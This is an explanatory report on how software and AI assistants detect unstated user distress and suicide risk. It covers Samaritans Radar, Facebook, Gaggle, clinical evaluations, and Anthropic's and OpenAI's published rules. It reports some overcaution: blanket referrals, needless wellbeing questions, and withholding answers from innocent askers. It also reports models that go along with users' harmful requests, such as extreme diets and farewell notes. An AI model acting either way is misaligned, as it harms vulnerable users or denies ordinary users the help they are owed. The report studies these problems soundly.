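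The higher rate of suicide attempts among people offered Simon and colleagues' online skills course is a reason to test support from software before counting it as care, even though the course was not a conversation with an assistant. Makers have mostly tested what their assistants write. In Anthropic's tests of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, compared with 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show whether the replies help users. Finding that out would take a trial like DISCOVER, with a conversation in place of the page.

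A sympathetic assistant could also replace the human help it is meant to lead to. Rottenberg's mother believes that ChatGPT kept her daughter from opening up to other people. She may be right, but her daughter might otherwise have told no one. A trial would therefore need to record how users feel and whether they talk to friends, relatives and doctors more or less than before.

How much follow-up an assistant needs also depends on the user's reply. If it asks the programmer with the threatening boss how they are holding up, they will probably say they are stressed and want the code to work. A kind sentence and working code may be all the follow-up they need. If the user who lost a job replies that they have been planning to end their life, the assistant can keep them company for a while, but a person has to be able to reach them.

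## What happened when earlier online services looked for distress?

A charity, two technology companies and many American schools have used software to try to connect people in distress with someone who could help. They made very different choices about whose permission to get and whom to tell.

### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, a British charity best known for its 24-hour helpline, launched a free Twitter plug-in called Radar on 29 October 2014. Once someone signed up, the software searched the public tweets of everyone they followed for phrases such as "hate myself" and "help me". When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on offering support. Samaritans wanted to give people a second chance to see a worrying tweet from a friend.

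The people who wrote the tweets had not agreed to this, and nobody told them about it. By 2 November, 3,000 people had activated Radar and it was reportedly tracking over 1.64 million accounts, according to Engadget's *Why Samaritans' app to spot depressed tweets does more harm than good* (2014). That is about 550 accounts per subscriber. To opt out, a Twitter user had to find out that Radar existed and then write to Samaritans to ask for an exemption.

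Samaritans argued that the tweets were public, so subscribers could have read them anyway, but few people are likely to see a tweet sent at three in the morning by someone with a handful of followers. Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* (2016) reports that people with mental health problems used Twitter to express themselves more intimately than the charity had expected. Some felt they would have to censor themselves. A former Samaritans volunteer asked what would happen if one of the followers getting the alerts was a stalker.

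Radar also seems to have been wrong most of the time. Digiday (2014) repeats a figure from The Register, a technology news site, that only 4% of the flagged tweets were genuine. It's unclear how anyone calculated this, so it is at best a rough guide, but a search for set phrases will pick up jokes and song lyrics. Samaritans had spent a year developing Radar with academic linguists, but most of the people who tested it had some connection to the project.

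Samaritans suspended Radar after nine days, apologised, and closed it permanently in March 2015. By then the UK's data protection regulator had told the charity in a letter that it thought Radar had risked causing distress and was unlikely to have complied with the law. Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) reproduces the letter. The regulator did not accept that Radar could freely use public tweets, because an email from a respected suicide charity changes how a friend reads a tweet, and the tweet's author might not have been in distress.

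The regulator knew of no complaint showing that Radar had harmed anyone, but there is also no evidence that it helped anyone. Samaritans had based the idea on a 2013 study that linked the rate of worrying tweets to the suicide rate. That link doesn't show that emailing a follower prevents suicides.

### Facebook's suicide-risk detection

Facebook's system has lasted much longer. For years the company had relied on users to report worrying posts. In 2017, after several people had streamed their suicides live, it began to search for such posts itself. Card (2018), in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*, explains how the system worked at the time:

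1. Classifiers scored the text of a post, and the comments under it, by how closely they resembled confirmed cases of suicidal expression.
2. A second model combined these scores with other details, such as the hour and the day of the week.
3. A trained reviewer read the posts that the software flagged.
4. If the reviewer thought the person was at risk, Facebook showed them helpline numbers and suggested contacting a friend. In serious cases it might also contact the local authorities.

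Early versions of the classifier flagged too many harmless posts to be useful, because people say things like "I have so much homework I want to kill myself". The engineers improved it by training it on posts that users had reported but reviewers had judged harmless, including many remarks like this.

Facebook has occasionally published how often it contacts emergency services. Rosen (2017), in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, reported over 100 wellness checks in a month. A year later the company's head of safety reported 3,500 in the past year, or about ten a day, according to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018). Facebook's parent company, Meta (2026), says it made over 19,000 referrals in 2025. Part of the increase may reflect a change in counting, since the 2018 figure left out cases that users had reported and the newer one may include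 them.

None of these figures tells us whether the person was suicidal or what happened after the police arrived. Facebook said it did not track the outcomes of its calls to the police, for privacy reasons, according to The New York Times' *In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role* (2018). The newspaper obtained four police reports:

- In South Carolina, Facebook gave the police the location of a man who was streaming a suicide attempt. Two other callers had not known where he was. Officers found him and took him to hospital.
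- In Massachusetts, Facebook called almost an hour after another police department had raised the alarm. The man had already died.
- In Georgia, officers had found the teenager before Facebook called. She survived.
- In Ohio, a woman had posted that she intended to kill herself when she got home. She told the officer she wasn't suicidal, but he said she must go to hospital, either voluntarily or in custody.

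Facebook may have saved a life in the first case. The Ohio case is harder to judge, because the woman may have been hiding her intentions or the officer may have forced a needless psychiatric assessment on her. Four reports are far too few to show how often the system helps.

Mason Marks, a health law scholar, argued that Facebook's scoring and police calls amounted to practising medicine, and that government agencies should make the company produce evidence of safety and effectiveness. He concludes in The Regulatory Review's *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (2019) that suicide prediction has high risks and unclear benefits, and that Facebook should do less of it. Ian Barnett and John Torous called the project innovative but wanted outside review and informed consent, as in clinical research, according to CBS News' *Facebook Screens Posts For Suicide Risk, And Health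 Experts Have Concerns*. Users could opt out only by not posting or by deleting their accounts.

Facebook replied that this was not health screening, saying it was looking for suicidal content and not measuring anyone's mental health. That is hard to accept, since software tested every post it covered and a high score led to further assessment. The results also affected people, since the police went to see the person who had written the post.

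Researchers might have obtained the missing outcome data by comparing countries that got Facebook's system early with countries that got it late, although the effect could have been too small to detect. The New York Times describes a US Department of Veterans Affairs programme that did collect results. It searches medical records for veterans at high risk and offers them appointments. Early findings showed fewer deaths among participants than among other veterans, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. A later review, *Facebook and Suicidal Behaviour*, still noted a lack of quantitative studies of prevention efforts on the site.

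Facebook's system excluded the European Union from the start. In 2019 Facebook approached Ireland's Data Protection Commission about extending it there, including alerts to the police and voluntary groups. The Journal's *'Needed further thinking'* (2021) reports that the regulator questioned the legal basis and the safeguards for sensitive data, and suggested that Facebook consult public health authorities first.

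Facebook (2020) switched on part of its suicide prevention technology in the EU. The software could make posts that probably broke the rules on suicide and self-harm less visible, and delete them if its confidence was high enough, but it could not send them to reviewers who might get the author help. This seems a poor compromise, because software still examined European users' posts for signs of suicide, and those who needed help were no more likely to get it. Meta's *Suicide prevention* page now says the company can use the technology to get people help "in many countries", without naming them.

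### Google's depression questionnaire

In August 2017, Google began offering the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, to people in the United States who searched for "clinical depression" on their phones. An information panel invited them to "check if you're clinically depressed", and tapping it opened the questionnaire. NAMI (2017), an American mental health charity that worked with Google on the feature, hoped that greater awareness would lead to quicker treatment.

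Here the user raised the subject by searching for "clinical depression". Some searchers are students or worried relatives, but they can easily ignore the panel. Bach (2017), in *Google Will Now Ask Users*, describes the questionnaire as a private self-assessment, so nobody gets an alert about the user.

The invitation overstated what the test could show, though, since by the Canadian estimate most adults who score 10 or more on the PHQ-9 are not depressed. A positive result is probably right more often among people who have just searched for depression, but it is less clear that the result helps them. In the German DISCOVER trial, showing people their score had no detectable effect on their depression. Google's users, unlike the trial's participants, had searched for information about depression, so they might be readier to act on a score.

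### School monitoring software

Schools in the United States use software to search students' work and messages for signs of self-harm, suicide, bullying and violence. Gaggle, one of the best-known products, can read emails, documents and calendar entries in a student's school account, according to the AI Incident Database. Gaggle says trained staff check what the software flags before they report it to the school. About 1,500 school districts use Gaggle, New West Record reports.

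In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 false alarms from homework, according to an Associated Press analysis in Fortune (2025). The alerts covered more than distress. Students in one photography class had to go to the principal's office because Gaggle had flagged possible nudity. If Gaggle's staff did check the alerts first, the figures also show that human reviewers can let many false alarms through.

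*Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an investigation by The Seattle Times and the Associated Press republished by Value the Markets, reports that alerts flagged nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, within a year. That was about 10% of the district, and at its arts school the share was about one in four. One student at the arts school had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene. A counsellor at another school defended even the false alarms, because they let her meet students she might not otherwise have met. That benefit depends on whether the meeting is friendly, who sends for the student, and why.

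Other consequences were worse. Vancouver's schools accidentally gave the reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, which anyone with the link could have read without a password, according to The Independent. Some of the documents described suicide attempts. Morning Sun's *Schools are using AI surveillance to protect students* (2025) reports that an offensive joke in an online chat with classmates triggered a school's software and led to the arrest of a 13-year-old girl. The joke was not a sign of distress, but when one system looks for both distress and threats, students have good reason to see it as a way to catch them misbehaving.

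Current and former students in Lawrence sued the school district in 2025. They allege that it searches everyone's private expression without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing, the Lawrence Journal-World reports. The district asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because it had stopped using Gaggle. Smith reports in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that the district did not tell the court it had switched to a similar product.

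### Who agreed, and who found out

| Service | Who decided to use it | Who gets the result | What anyone measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samaritans Radar | A follower of the person monitored | That follower | Sign-ups, and a doubtful accuracy figure |
| Facebook's detection | The company | Its reviewers, and sometimes emergency services | Referrals, but not their outcomes |
| Google's questionnaire | The user | The user | No health results at launch |
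| School monitoring | The school district | The vendor's staff, then the school, and sometimes the police | Alerts and false alarms |

None of these measurements shows that anyone's health improved, although Facebook has had since 2017 to find out how often its service saves a life. The services may still be useful, and the man in South Carolina may well owe his life to one of them.

Most of the complaints were about software alerting other people, and an assistant can ask a user a question without doing that. If it does alert someone, it matters who chose that person. Radar let any follower sign up to receive alerts about a user, whereas OpenAI's Trusted Contact lets the user choose.

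### When the detector is also the conversation partner

Meta has extended the same approach to its assistant, Meta AI. In July 2026 Meta announced that parents who use Instagram's supervision tools would get an alert if their teenager's chats with the assistant suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm. A separate AI system looks for such chats, and staff review each one before an alert goes out. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent anyway and accepts that some of these alerts will be unnecessary. It was also building a way to contact emergency services about users of any age who seem to be at imminent risk.

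Unlike the earlier detectors, an assistant can ask users what they meant, which is a great advantage. Radar could only forward a tweet. An assistant that reads the remark about homework can ask whether it is just the homework, and the answer may settle the matter before anyone else hears about it. Some people will deny being suicidal when they are, but even a denial gives the assistant more information than Facebook's reviewers had.

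Facebook's reviewers found that the most serious cases tended to attract comments such as "Tell me where you are" from people who knew the author. An AI assistant lacks this signal because the user's friends don't see a private chat.

For the same reason, an alert from an assistant reveals more than Radar's emails did. Samaritans could argue that the tweets were already public, but a user may have told the assistant something they have told nobody else, as Sophie Rottenberg did. If people come to expect an assistant to alert a parent or the police when they confide in it, some will stop confiding. They would lose whatever comfort the conversation gave them, and the software would no longer get the cues it depends on. Nobody seems to know how many users would react this way, but the Twitter users who objected to Radar expected to do the same.

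An assistant's maker is also in a better position than Facebook was to learn what happened next, because the assistant may be talking to the same person the next morning. Facebook called the police and did not follow up. However, the people who return are not a representative sample, since they exclude anyone who died and may exclude people who felt betrayed by an alert.

An assistant that only asks the user, and tells nobody else, is closer to Google's questionnaire than to Radar. But Google's users had already searched for depression, and they could scroll past the panel. A question from an assistant halfway through fixing someone's code is harder to ignore, and a user who brushes it off may wonder whether the assistant will treat them differently afterward.

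## Can assistants notice distress that users have not stated?

Current assistants rarely respond badly to users who write that they want to die, but they do worse with users who only hint at it. There is almost no published evidence on how well they respond to people like the programmer with the threatening boss, whose remark may not be a sign of distress.

AI assistants score high on tests in which users state their distress explicitly. In Anthropic's tests, the three Claude 4.5 models responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of single messages that involved clear risk. In OpenAI's tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the share of GPT-5's replies that met the company's standards rose from 27% for the August 2025 version to 92% for the October version. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI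 models, and found almost no cases in which the newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide.

These scores are weaker evidence of detection than they seem, because a model can correctly refuse to tell someone how to hurt themselves without having noticed anything about their state of mind. Anthropic also wrote ambiguous test messages, some of which express distress indirectly, but it reports single-message scores only for the clearly risky requests and the harmless ones.

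### How the detection works

The simplest method is to let the model read the conversation. A language model processes what the user has written so far in a chat before each reply, so a remark about a lost job can affect how it answers a question twenty messages later. The maker shapes how the model responds to such remarks by rewarding suitable replies in training and by giving it standing instructions before every chat. This method needs no threshold and produces no score. Its drawback is that the reply is usually the only evidence of whether the model detected distress.

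A company can also run a separate classifier, such as the one behind Claude's crisis banner. A classifier either flags a conversation or doesn't, so the company can count its mistakes. But Anthropic's covers only suicide and self-harm, so it shouldn't flag a user who is miserable but shows no sign of either.

Both methods can fail when the cue is in an earlier conversation. Suppose a user writes on Monday that they have lost their job and see no way forward. On Thursday they open a new chat and ask a factual question that may or may not be harmless, with no cue to their distress.

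OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, not for general personalisation. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note, how much earlier conversation it should draw on, and how long it should influence replies.

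OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to make better use of context within a single chat. The company reports these improvements in how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe reply:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI doesn't give the starting scores, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. The test conversations imitated high-risk situations and were deliberately hard, so the figures don't describe typical use. The notes cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so the figures don't apply to ordinary depression either.

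Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is decent, but a mistake in a note could do more damage than a mistake in a reply, which the user can correct. A wrong note can affect later conversations that the user thinks of as fresh starts.

OpenAI then compared everyday chats with and without the notes, and users had no meaningful preference for either. This suggests that the notes don't make ChatGPT noticeably worse at ordinary tasks. The comparison didn't measure how many people have a note about them although they were never in danger.

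### Tests built on hints

The Seattle company mpathic ran the most direct test of whether assistants notice indirect cues. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports that 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, with both explicit and subtle signs of risk. The company used them to test six leading models. In a second set of conversations, about eating disorders, some simulated users presented the problem as dieting, discipline or fitness.

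The models generally handled explicit risk better than subtle risk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest overall on the suicide role plays, and GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful replies. All six did worse on eating disorders, where they missed subtle but critical clues. Their advice also tended to get worse as conversations went on.

Axios reports the ranking but not the scores, so it's hard to say how large the gap between explicit and subtle risk is. The leading labs also pay mpathic to help improve their models, which gives the company a commercial reason to find problems and perhaps another to avoid embarrassing its customers.

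Danielle Schlosser, one of mpathic's founders, blames part of the problem on models' tendency to agree with the user. A request for help with an extreme diet looks like any other task, and a model trained to be helpful may simply write the meal plan.

Transluce similarly found that many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models would still help with creative writing when the details suggested that it might be about the user's own suicide, and in a few cases they helped with farewell notes to relatives. This is a concern for general-purpose assistants because they are meant to help with practical tasks.

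Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* describes hundreds of conversations that Annika Schoene and Cansu Canca held with eight chatbots about 16 conditions, including substance use, bipolar disorder and insomnia. Most of the models resisted repeated attempts to get harmful information about suicide and self-harm, but did much worse on the other conditions. The latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek all had failure rates of 81% on sensitive mental health questions, while Claude did best overall.

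The chatbots failed more often when the researchers hid the user's intent, for instance by posing as a novelist who needed details about postpartum depression. But these tests measured whether a chatbot gave out harmful information, not whether it noticed distress. A real novelist could send the same message as a distressed user posing as one. A chatbot can't distinguish them by the text alone, but it might by asking a question.

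Earlier chatbots also handled hints of distress badly. In 2025, Moore and colleagues gave several of them a message much like the one from the user who lost a job, and some only answered the factual question. Newer models have since replaced those chatbots, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

### Experts disagree about the same messages

To measure how well software detects distress, someone has to decide which messages show it. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) collected more than 239,000 messages from 12 public mental health datasets. Four experts with backgrounds in psychology and mental health, including personal experience, sorted 206 of them into six kinds of crisis or "no crisis".

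Any two experts chose the same label for only about two-thirds of the messages. When one expert labeled a message as an anxiety crisis, another labeled it as no crisis about half the time. They rarely confused the more clear-cut categories.

gpt-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, agreed with the experts on 74% of the messages, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. It could therefore sort these messages about as consistently as a specialist, but this doesn't show that its answers were right, because many borderline messages have no agreed right answer. Anyone who claims that a classifier detects distress with 95% accuracy should explain whose judgement they counted as correct.

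Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues then tested how five models replied to 2,046 other messages. The average scores were high, but some replies failed badly. For messages about self-harm, 1.2% of gpt-5-nano's replies were harmful, compared with 17.5% of grok-4-fast's. All five models handled indirect or ambiguous signals poorly and relied heavily on formulaic replies. The models are old now, and each one saw a single message with no earlier conversation, which makes hints harder to interpret. Another language model graded the replies on a five-point scale. Its scores were within one point of the human experts' scores 84% of the time, while the two experts were that close to each other 95% of the time.

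### What ordinary language reveals about depression

Depression is easier to check than distress because researchers can compare what people write with a diagnosis. Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues did this in *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (2018) with 683 American emergency department patients who agreed to share their Facebook posts. Of these patients, 114 had a diagnosis of depression in their records.

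Using only posts written before the diagnosis, the software ranked a depressed patient above one who wasn't depressed 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to 72% with posts from just the six months before the diagnosis. The signs included references to sadness and loneliness, and more use of words such as "I" and "me". So language carries some information about depression before a doctor records it, but not nearly enough to tell a particular person that they are depressed.

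The software is also less accurate on unfamiliar text. In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) trained depression classifiers on data from one social media platform and tested them on others, and performance dropped substantially. They also found quirks in the data that can make a classifier look better than it is.

The signs also differ between groups of people. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai et al., 2024) compared Black and White Americans who wrote in English. More severe depression went with more use of "I" among the White participants but not among the Black participants. Models that predicted depression fairly well for White people did poorly for Black people, even when the researchers trained them only on Black people's posts. A sign of depression that doesn't carry over between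 two groups who speak the same language in the same country may not work in Hindi or Arabic either.

An assistant also has less revealing text to analyze. Facebook posts are about the writer's life, while a request for code may be one line of instructions and forty lines pasted from elsewhere. A current model could probably find more signs of depression in the Facebook posts than the 2018 software did, but a request for code or a formula may not contain any.

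Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues note that language models have matched clinicians at detecting suicidal thoughts in some settings. Those tests mostly used structured text or text that clinicians had written, which differs from the messages people write when they want help with a spreadsheet.

### Noticing a risk and then backing away

Noticing distress is of little use if the assistant's reply pushes the user away. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, recruited 43 American therapists and trainees to test OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

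Each participant played fictional clients who revealed seven risk factors for suicide one at a time. These included hopelessness, a stressful event and a past suicide attempt. Participants put each statement into their own words, then recorded whether the model's reply named the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, gave a specific service to contact, and invited the client to say more. The sessions produced 829 rated replies.

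The model nearly always expressed empathy and told the client to seek support, but it addressed the danger much less consistently. In a first message, it acknowledged a history of self-injury 85% of the time but past suicidal thoughts only 27% of the time. It named a specific service to contact in 41% of its replies.

Only 14% of the replies invited the client to keep talking. As the signs of risk built up over seven messages, the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk but less likely to invite the client to continue. By the seventh message, an invitation was only 16% as likely as in the first. Judd and colleagues worry that a user could experience this as rejection and stop looking for help.

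The experiment cannot separate the effect of growing danger from that of a longer conversation, because every message added another risk factor. The model might also stop asking follow-up questions in a long chat about gardening. The result comes from one open model, comparable to GPT-4o mini, and the big commercial assistants may behave differently.

Some assistants can at least recover when a conversation has started badly. Anthropic had newer Claude models pick up partway through real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 73%, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1.

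### The newest models

Newer models are not always better at this. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had got worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm. It said it had largely fixed the problem by changing the standing instructions on claude.ai. This fix doesn't automatically reach people who use these models through another company's product, which may have its own instructions.

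Researchers cited in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* complain that Anthropic disclosed the decline quietly, under a reassuring headline. They also say that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 show similar declines. The complaint seems fair, although the researchers know about the decline only because Anthropic published it.

Transluce's results give some reason to doubt how much standing instructions achieve. It found that, apart from the banners with crisis services, models were not generally safer in their makers' own apps than when developers used them directly. Anthropic's fix could still have worked, because a general finding across several companies can have exceptions.

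OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, reports that the model replies more safely than its predecessor in serious cases where the danger is apparent from the wider context rather than from an explicit request. These cases include violence and other dangers as well as suicide, so the result doesn't specifically measure how well the model notices distress.

The tests are getting broader. Anthropic now evaluates its models on disordered eating, where mpathic found all six models weak, separately from suicide and self-harm. Most earlier tests had concentrated on emergencies, so OpenAI worked with more than 80 licensed mental health experts to develop the test conversations presented in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes results on this test and on a second one in which simulated users try to provoke bad replies.

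Outside testers have trouble keeping up with new releases. Transluce covered models released up to July 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced new ones on 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed eight days later. Readers must therefore rely mainly on the developers for information about how well the newest assistants pick up hints of distress.

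### False alarms in everyday requests

Most people who ask for a spreadsheet formula are not distressed, and nobody seems to have measured how often an assistant wrongly treats them as if they were. The closest published figures all measure something else.

Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 each refused 0.075% of harmless requests on subjects such as suicide prevention research, or about one in 1,300, and that Haiku 4.5 refused none. But refusal rates don't measure how often an assistant asks about distress needlessly. An assistant that adds up a column of numbers as requested, then asks whether everything is all right at home, would pass this test because it hasn't refused anything. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 also refuses very few harmless requests, but that result has the same limitation.

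Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues came a little closer, because 1,231 of their test messages showed no crisis. Each model answered each of those messages three times. Replies that wrongly assumed a crisis or frightened the user got the lowest score, which each model received for 3 to 14 of its roughly 3,700 replies. That is a very good result, but the messages came from datasets about mental health, where a remark about the user's feelings is seldom out of place. A reply with a needless "How are you holding up?" would probably have lost a point or two at most.

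MentalHealthBench includes everyday stress and difficult relationships, but in conversations that are already about those topics. Anthropic checks that Claude offers crisis services without being overbearing, but only in conversations about suicide and self-harm.

A suitable test would not be hard to design. Volunteers could fill in a wellbeing questionnaire and then use an assistant as they normally do for code, letters and recipes. Researchers would count how often the assistant commented on a volunteer's mood and compare those comments with the questionnaire answers. The study would have to be large enough to detect rare mistakes, because assistants have so many users that even a rare mistake would affect many people.

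Until someone runs such a test, companies have a much stronger reason to avoid missing a crisis than to avoid asking a needless question. Families have sued over missed crises, and most published tests measure them. A company that trains its models to do well on those tests could end up with an assistant that asks about distress far too often, and its published scores might not show it.

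## What are assistants now told and required to do?

In their published rules, Anthropic and OpenAI tell their assistants to look out for signs of serious trouble that a user has not mentioned, and to respond to them. The rules contain no instruction to screen users. American state laws require less. The main ones require a chatbot to give crisis contacts to someone who has already talked about suicide.

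### Anthropic's instructions to Claude

Askell and colleagues list five things that Claude should consider when someone gives it a task: what the user is asking for, what they want it for, their unstated preferences, their right to make their own decisions, and their wellbeing. The programmer with the threatening boss is the example for wellbeing. Claude "might notice this stress and consider whether to address it", and its care for users should not be paternalistic. Because the wording is "might" and "consider", Claude is free to fix the code and say nothing about the boss.

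The constitution generally favours judgement over fixed rules. One of its examples of a bad rule is always recommending professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't serve the person. Askell and colleagues fear that training Claude to follow this rule might teach it more broadly that covering itself matters more than meeting the person's needs. They do accept fixed rules where mistakes would be serious enough.

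Anthropic also gives Claude a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before every chat in its apps. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes the version of 9 November 2026, which is much more specific than the constitution:

- If someone shows signs of an illness they don't recognise, such as mania or psychosis, Claude should share its concern openly. It can suggest that they talk to a professional or someone they trust.
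- Claude should stay alert to problems that only become clear as a conversation develops.
- If someone mentions distress or a difficult experience and then asks for information that could be used for self-harm, Claude should withhold the information and talk about the distress.
- If someone asks a purely factual question about suicide, Claude should add a note at the end offering to help them find support if they need it.
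- If someone shows signs of disordered eating, Claude should give no specific numbers or plans for diet or exercise for the rest of the conversation.
- If Claude suspects a mental health crisis, it should express its concern and offer resources, but avoid "safety assessment questions".

The first rule is the closest to this report's question, but its examples are mania, psychosis, dissociation and losing touch with reality. They don't include depression, which is far more common. The words "such as" mean the rule could still cover depression, but it seems to be written more for people with false beliefs than for people who are quietly miserable.

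The note on factual questions is the nearest thing in the prompt to a blanket referral, because the topic triggers it even if the user shows no sign of distress. A student nurse revising for an exam on suicide prevention would get the same offer of help as someone in danger. The offer is mild, since Claude lists no specific services unless the user asks. But Anthropic justifies it as "an abundance of caution", and it looks rather like the kind of rule that the constitution warns against.

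The ban on safety assessment questions is the most surprising. Anthropic doesn't define the term, but clinicians usually mean questions about whether someone is thinking of suicide, has a plan and could carry it out. Anthropic gives no reason for the ban in the prompt. Fear of planting the idea would be a poor one, because the trials of asking about suicide found no general increase in suicidal thoughts. The reason may be that clinicians use the answers to decide what to do next, but Claude can't arrange a hospital bed or a visit. Several such questions in a row might also feel like an interrogation.

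But the rule applies only when Claude suspects a crisis, so Claude may ask the programmer how they are holding up but should not ask the person who lost a job whether they are thinking of suicide. This is odd, because a stronger sign of distress is normally a stronger reason to ask. The rule also keeps Claude from checking its suspicion in the simplest way, which is to ask.

Anthropic seems to have changed its mind about this rule, or at least about where to put it. The rule was in the 18 January version of Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), missing from the first Opus 5 prompt on 24 July, and back by 30 October. The published prompts don't explain either change.

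The Opus 5 prompt also says that shorter replies are safer if a conversation "feels risky or off", which could work against the wellbeing rules. The instruction makes sense where it appears, among the rules on child safety and weapons. But if Claude applied it to a suicidal user, it might behave like OLMo in the study by Judd and colleagues, which became less likely to invite people to keep talking as the signs of risk built up.

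Claude may get different instructions in other Anthropic products. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, points out that Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its website and phone app but not for Claude Code, its programming tool. The programmer with the threatening boss may well be using Claude Code. Even in the main apps, Claude gets extra unpublished text that depends on which features are switched on.

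The published safety scores also don't show how well these instructions work, because Anthropic ran its suicide and self-harm tests of the Claude 4.5 models without the system prompt. It did this to see the models' own tendencies more clearly. That is a sensible way to test training, but people who use the app talk to a model that also has the system prompt.

### OpenAI's instructions to ChatGPT

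OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI trains its models to follow it but admits that they don't yet fully do so. The version of 27 October 2025 forbids models to encourage or enable self-harm. If someone hasn't said they are in danger but the context "strongly suggests a credible risk" to their safety or life, the model should respond as supportively as if they had said so. OpenAI said that month that it had updated the document to state more explicitly that models should pay closer attention to indirect signals.

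The *Model Spec* describes two kinds of signal. One is an indirect expression, such as a user wondering whether everyone would be better off without them. The other is an ambiguous statement combined with worrying details. In the example, which is almost the same as the third user's case at the start of this report, someone says they have lost their job and can't pay the rent, then asks a factual question. The approved reply expresses concern for the person's safety and suggests a professional or a helpline, without answering the question. OpenAI marks a reply as a violation if it offers sympathy and then answers the question.

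The approved reply says "if you're feeling like you might harm yourself" and refers the person to a helpline without asking whether they are suicidal. Someone with an innocent reason for asking gets no answer and has to explain themselves to get any further. OpenAI presumably thinks this is a minor harm compared with answering someone who is suicidal, and with a cue this strong it is probably right. But asking the person whether they are suicidal could have reduced the harm from both mistakes.

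OpenAI gives its rules different levels of authority. The rule on self-harm is at the highest level, called "root", so neither users nor developers who build products on OpenAI's models can override it. The rule on being supportive when people discuss mental health is at a lower level, and users or developers can override it. The developer of a recipe app could therefore tell the model not to offer sympathy, but could not tell it to ignore a credible risk to life.

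The *Model Spec* also covers mania and delusions. In one example, a user who feels incredible after two nights without sleep wants the cheapest flight to Iceland the next day, to "connect the final dots". Instead of looking for flights, the approved reply mentions the lack of sleep, suggests rest and encourages the user to talk to a professional or someone close to them, even though the user hasn't complained of anything.

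In another example, a user believes that newscasters can read their thoughts. If the user seems untroubled, the assistant in the approved reply gently asks whether the newscasters have ever failed to mention something the user was thinking about. If the user says the experience is becoming stressful, the assistant suggests seeing a clinician and gives crisis contacts. OpenAI therefore approves of questions in some conversations about mental health, at least when they help someone examine a belief.

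The clearest example in OpenAI's *Model Spec* of when to speak up unasked is a user on a video call who walks away from a pan on the stove. The assistant should say nothing at first, because a warning would be premature. When black smoke starts to rise, it should speak, and staying silent would be a violation. OpenAI doesn't apply the example to mood, but it fits the three users quite well. The person with the spreadsheet gives the assistant even less reason to speak than the unattended pan does.

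In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec. Under these principles, the model should take extra care with teenagers over self-harm, disordered eating and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour, without talking down to them or treating them as adults. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) calls the Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

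Google's public policy guidelines for its Gemini app cover this subject in less detail. They list instructions for suicide and self-harm among the things Gemini should not produce, a rule an assistant can follow without noticing anything about the user.

Here is how the two fuller sets of rules apply to the three users:

| User | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Wants a spreadsheet formula | No reason to raise wellbeing | No reason to raise wellbeing |
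| Needs code fixed or the boss will fire them | Claude may notice the stress and consider mentioning it | The self-harm rule doesn't apply, because nothing suggests a risk to life |
| Lost a job, then asks a question with a possible link to self-harm | Withhold the information and address the distress | Withhold the information, express concern and suggest help |

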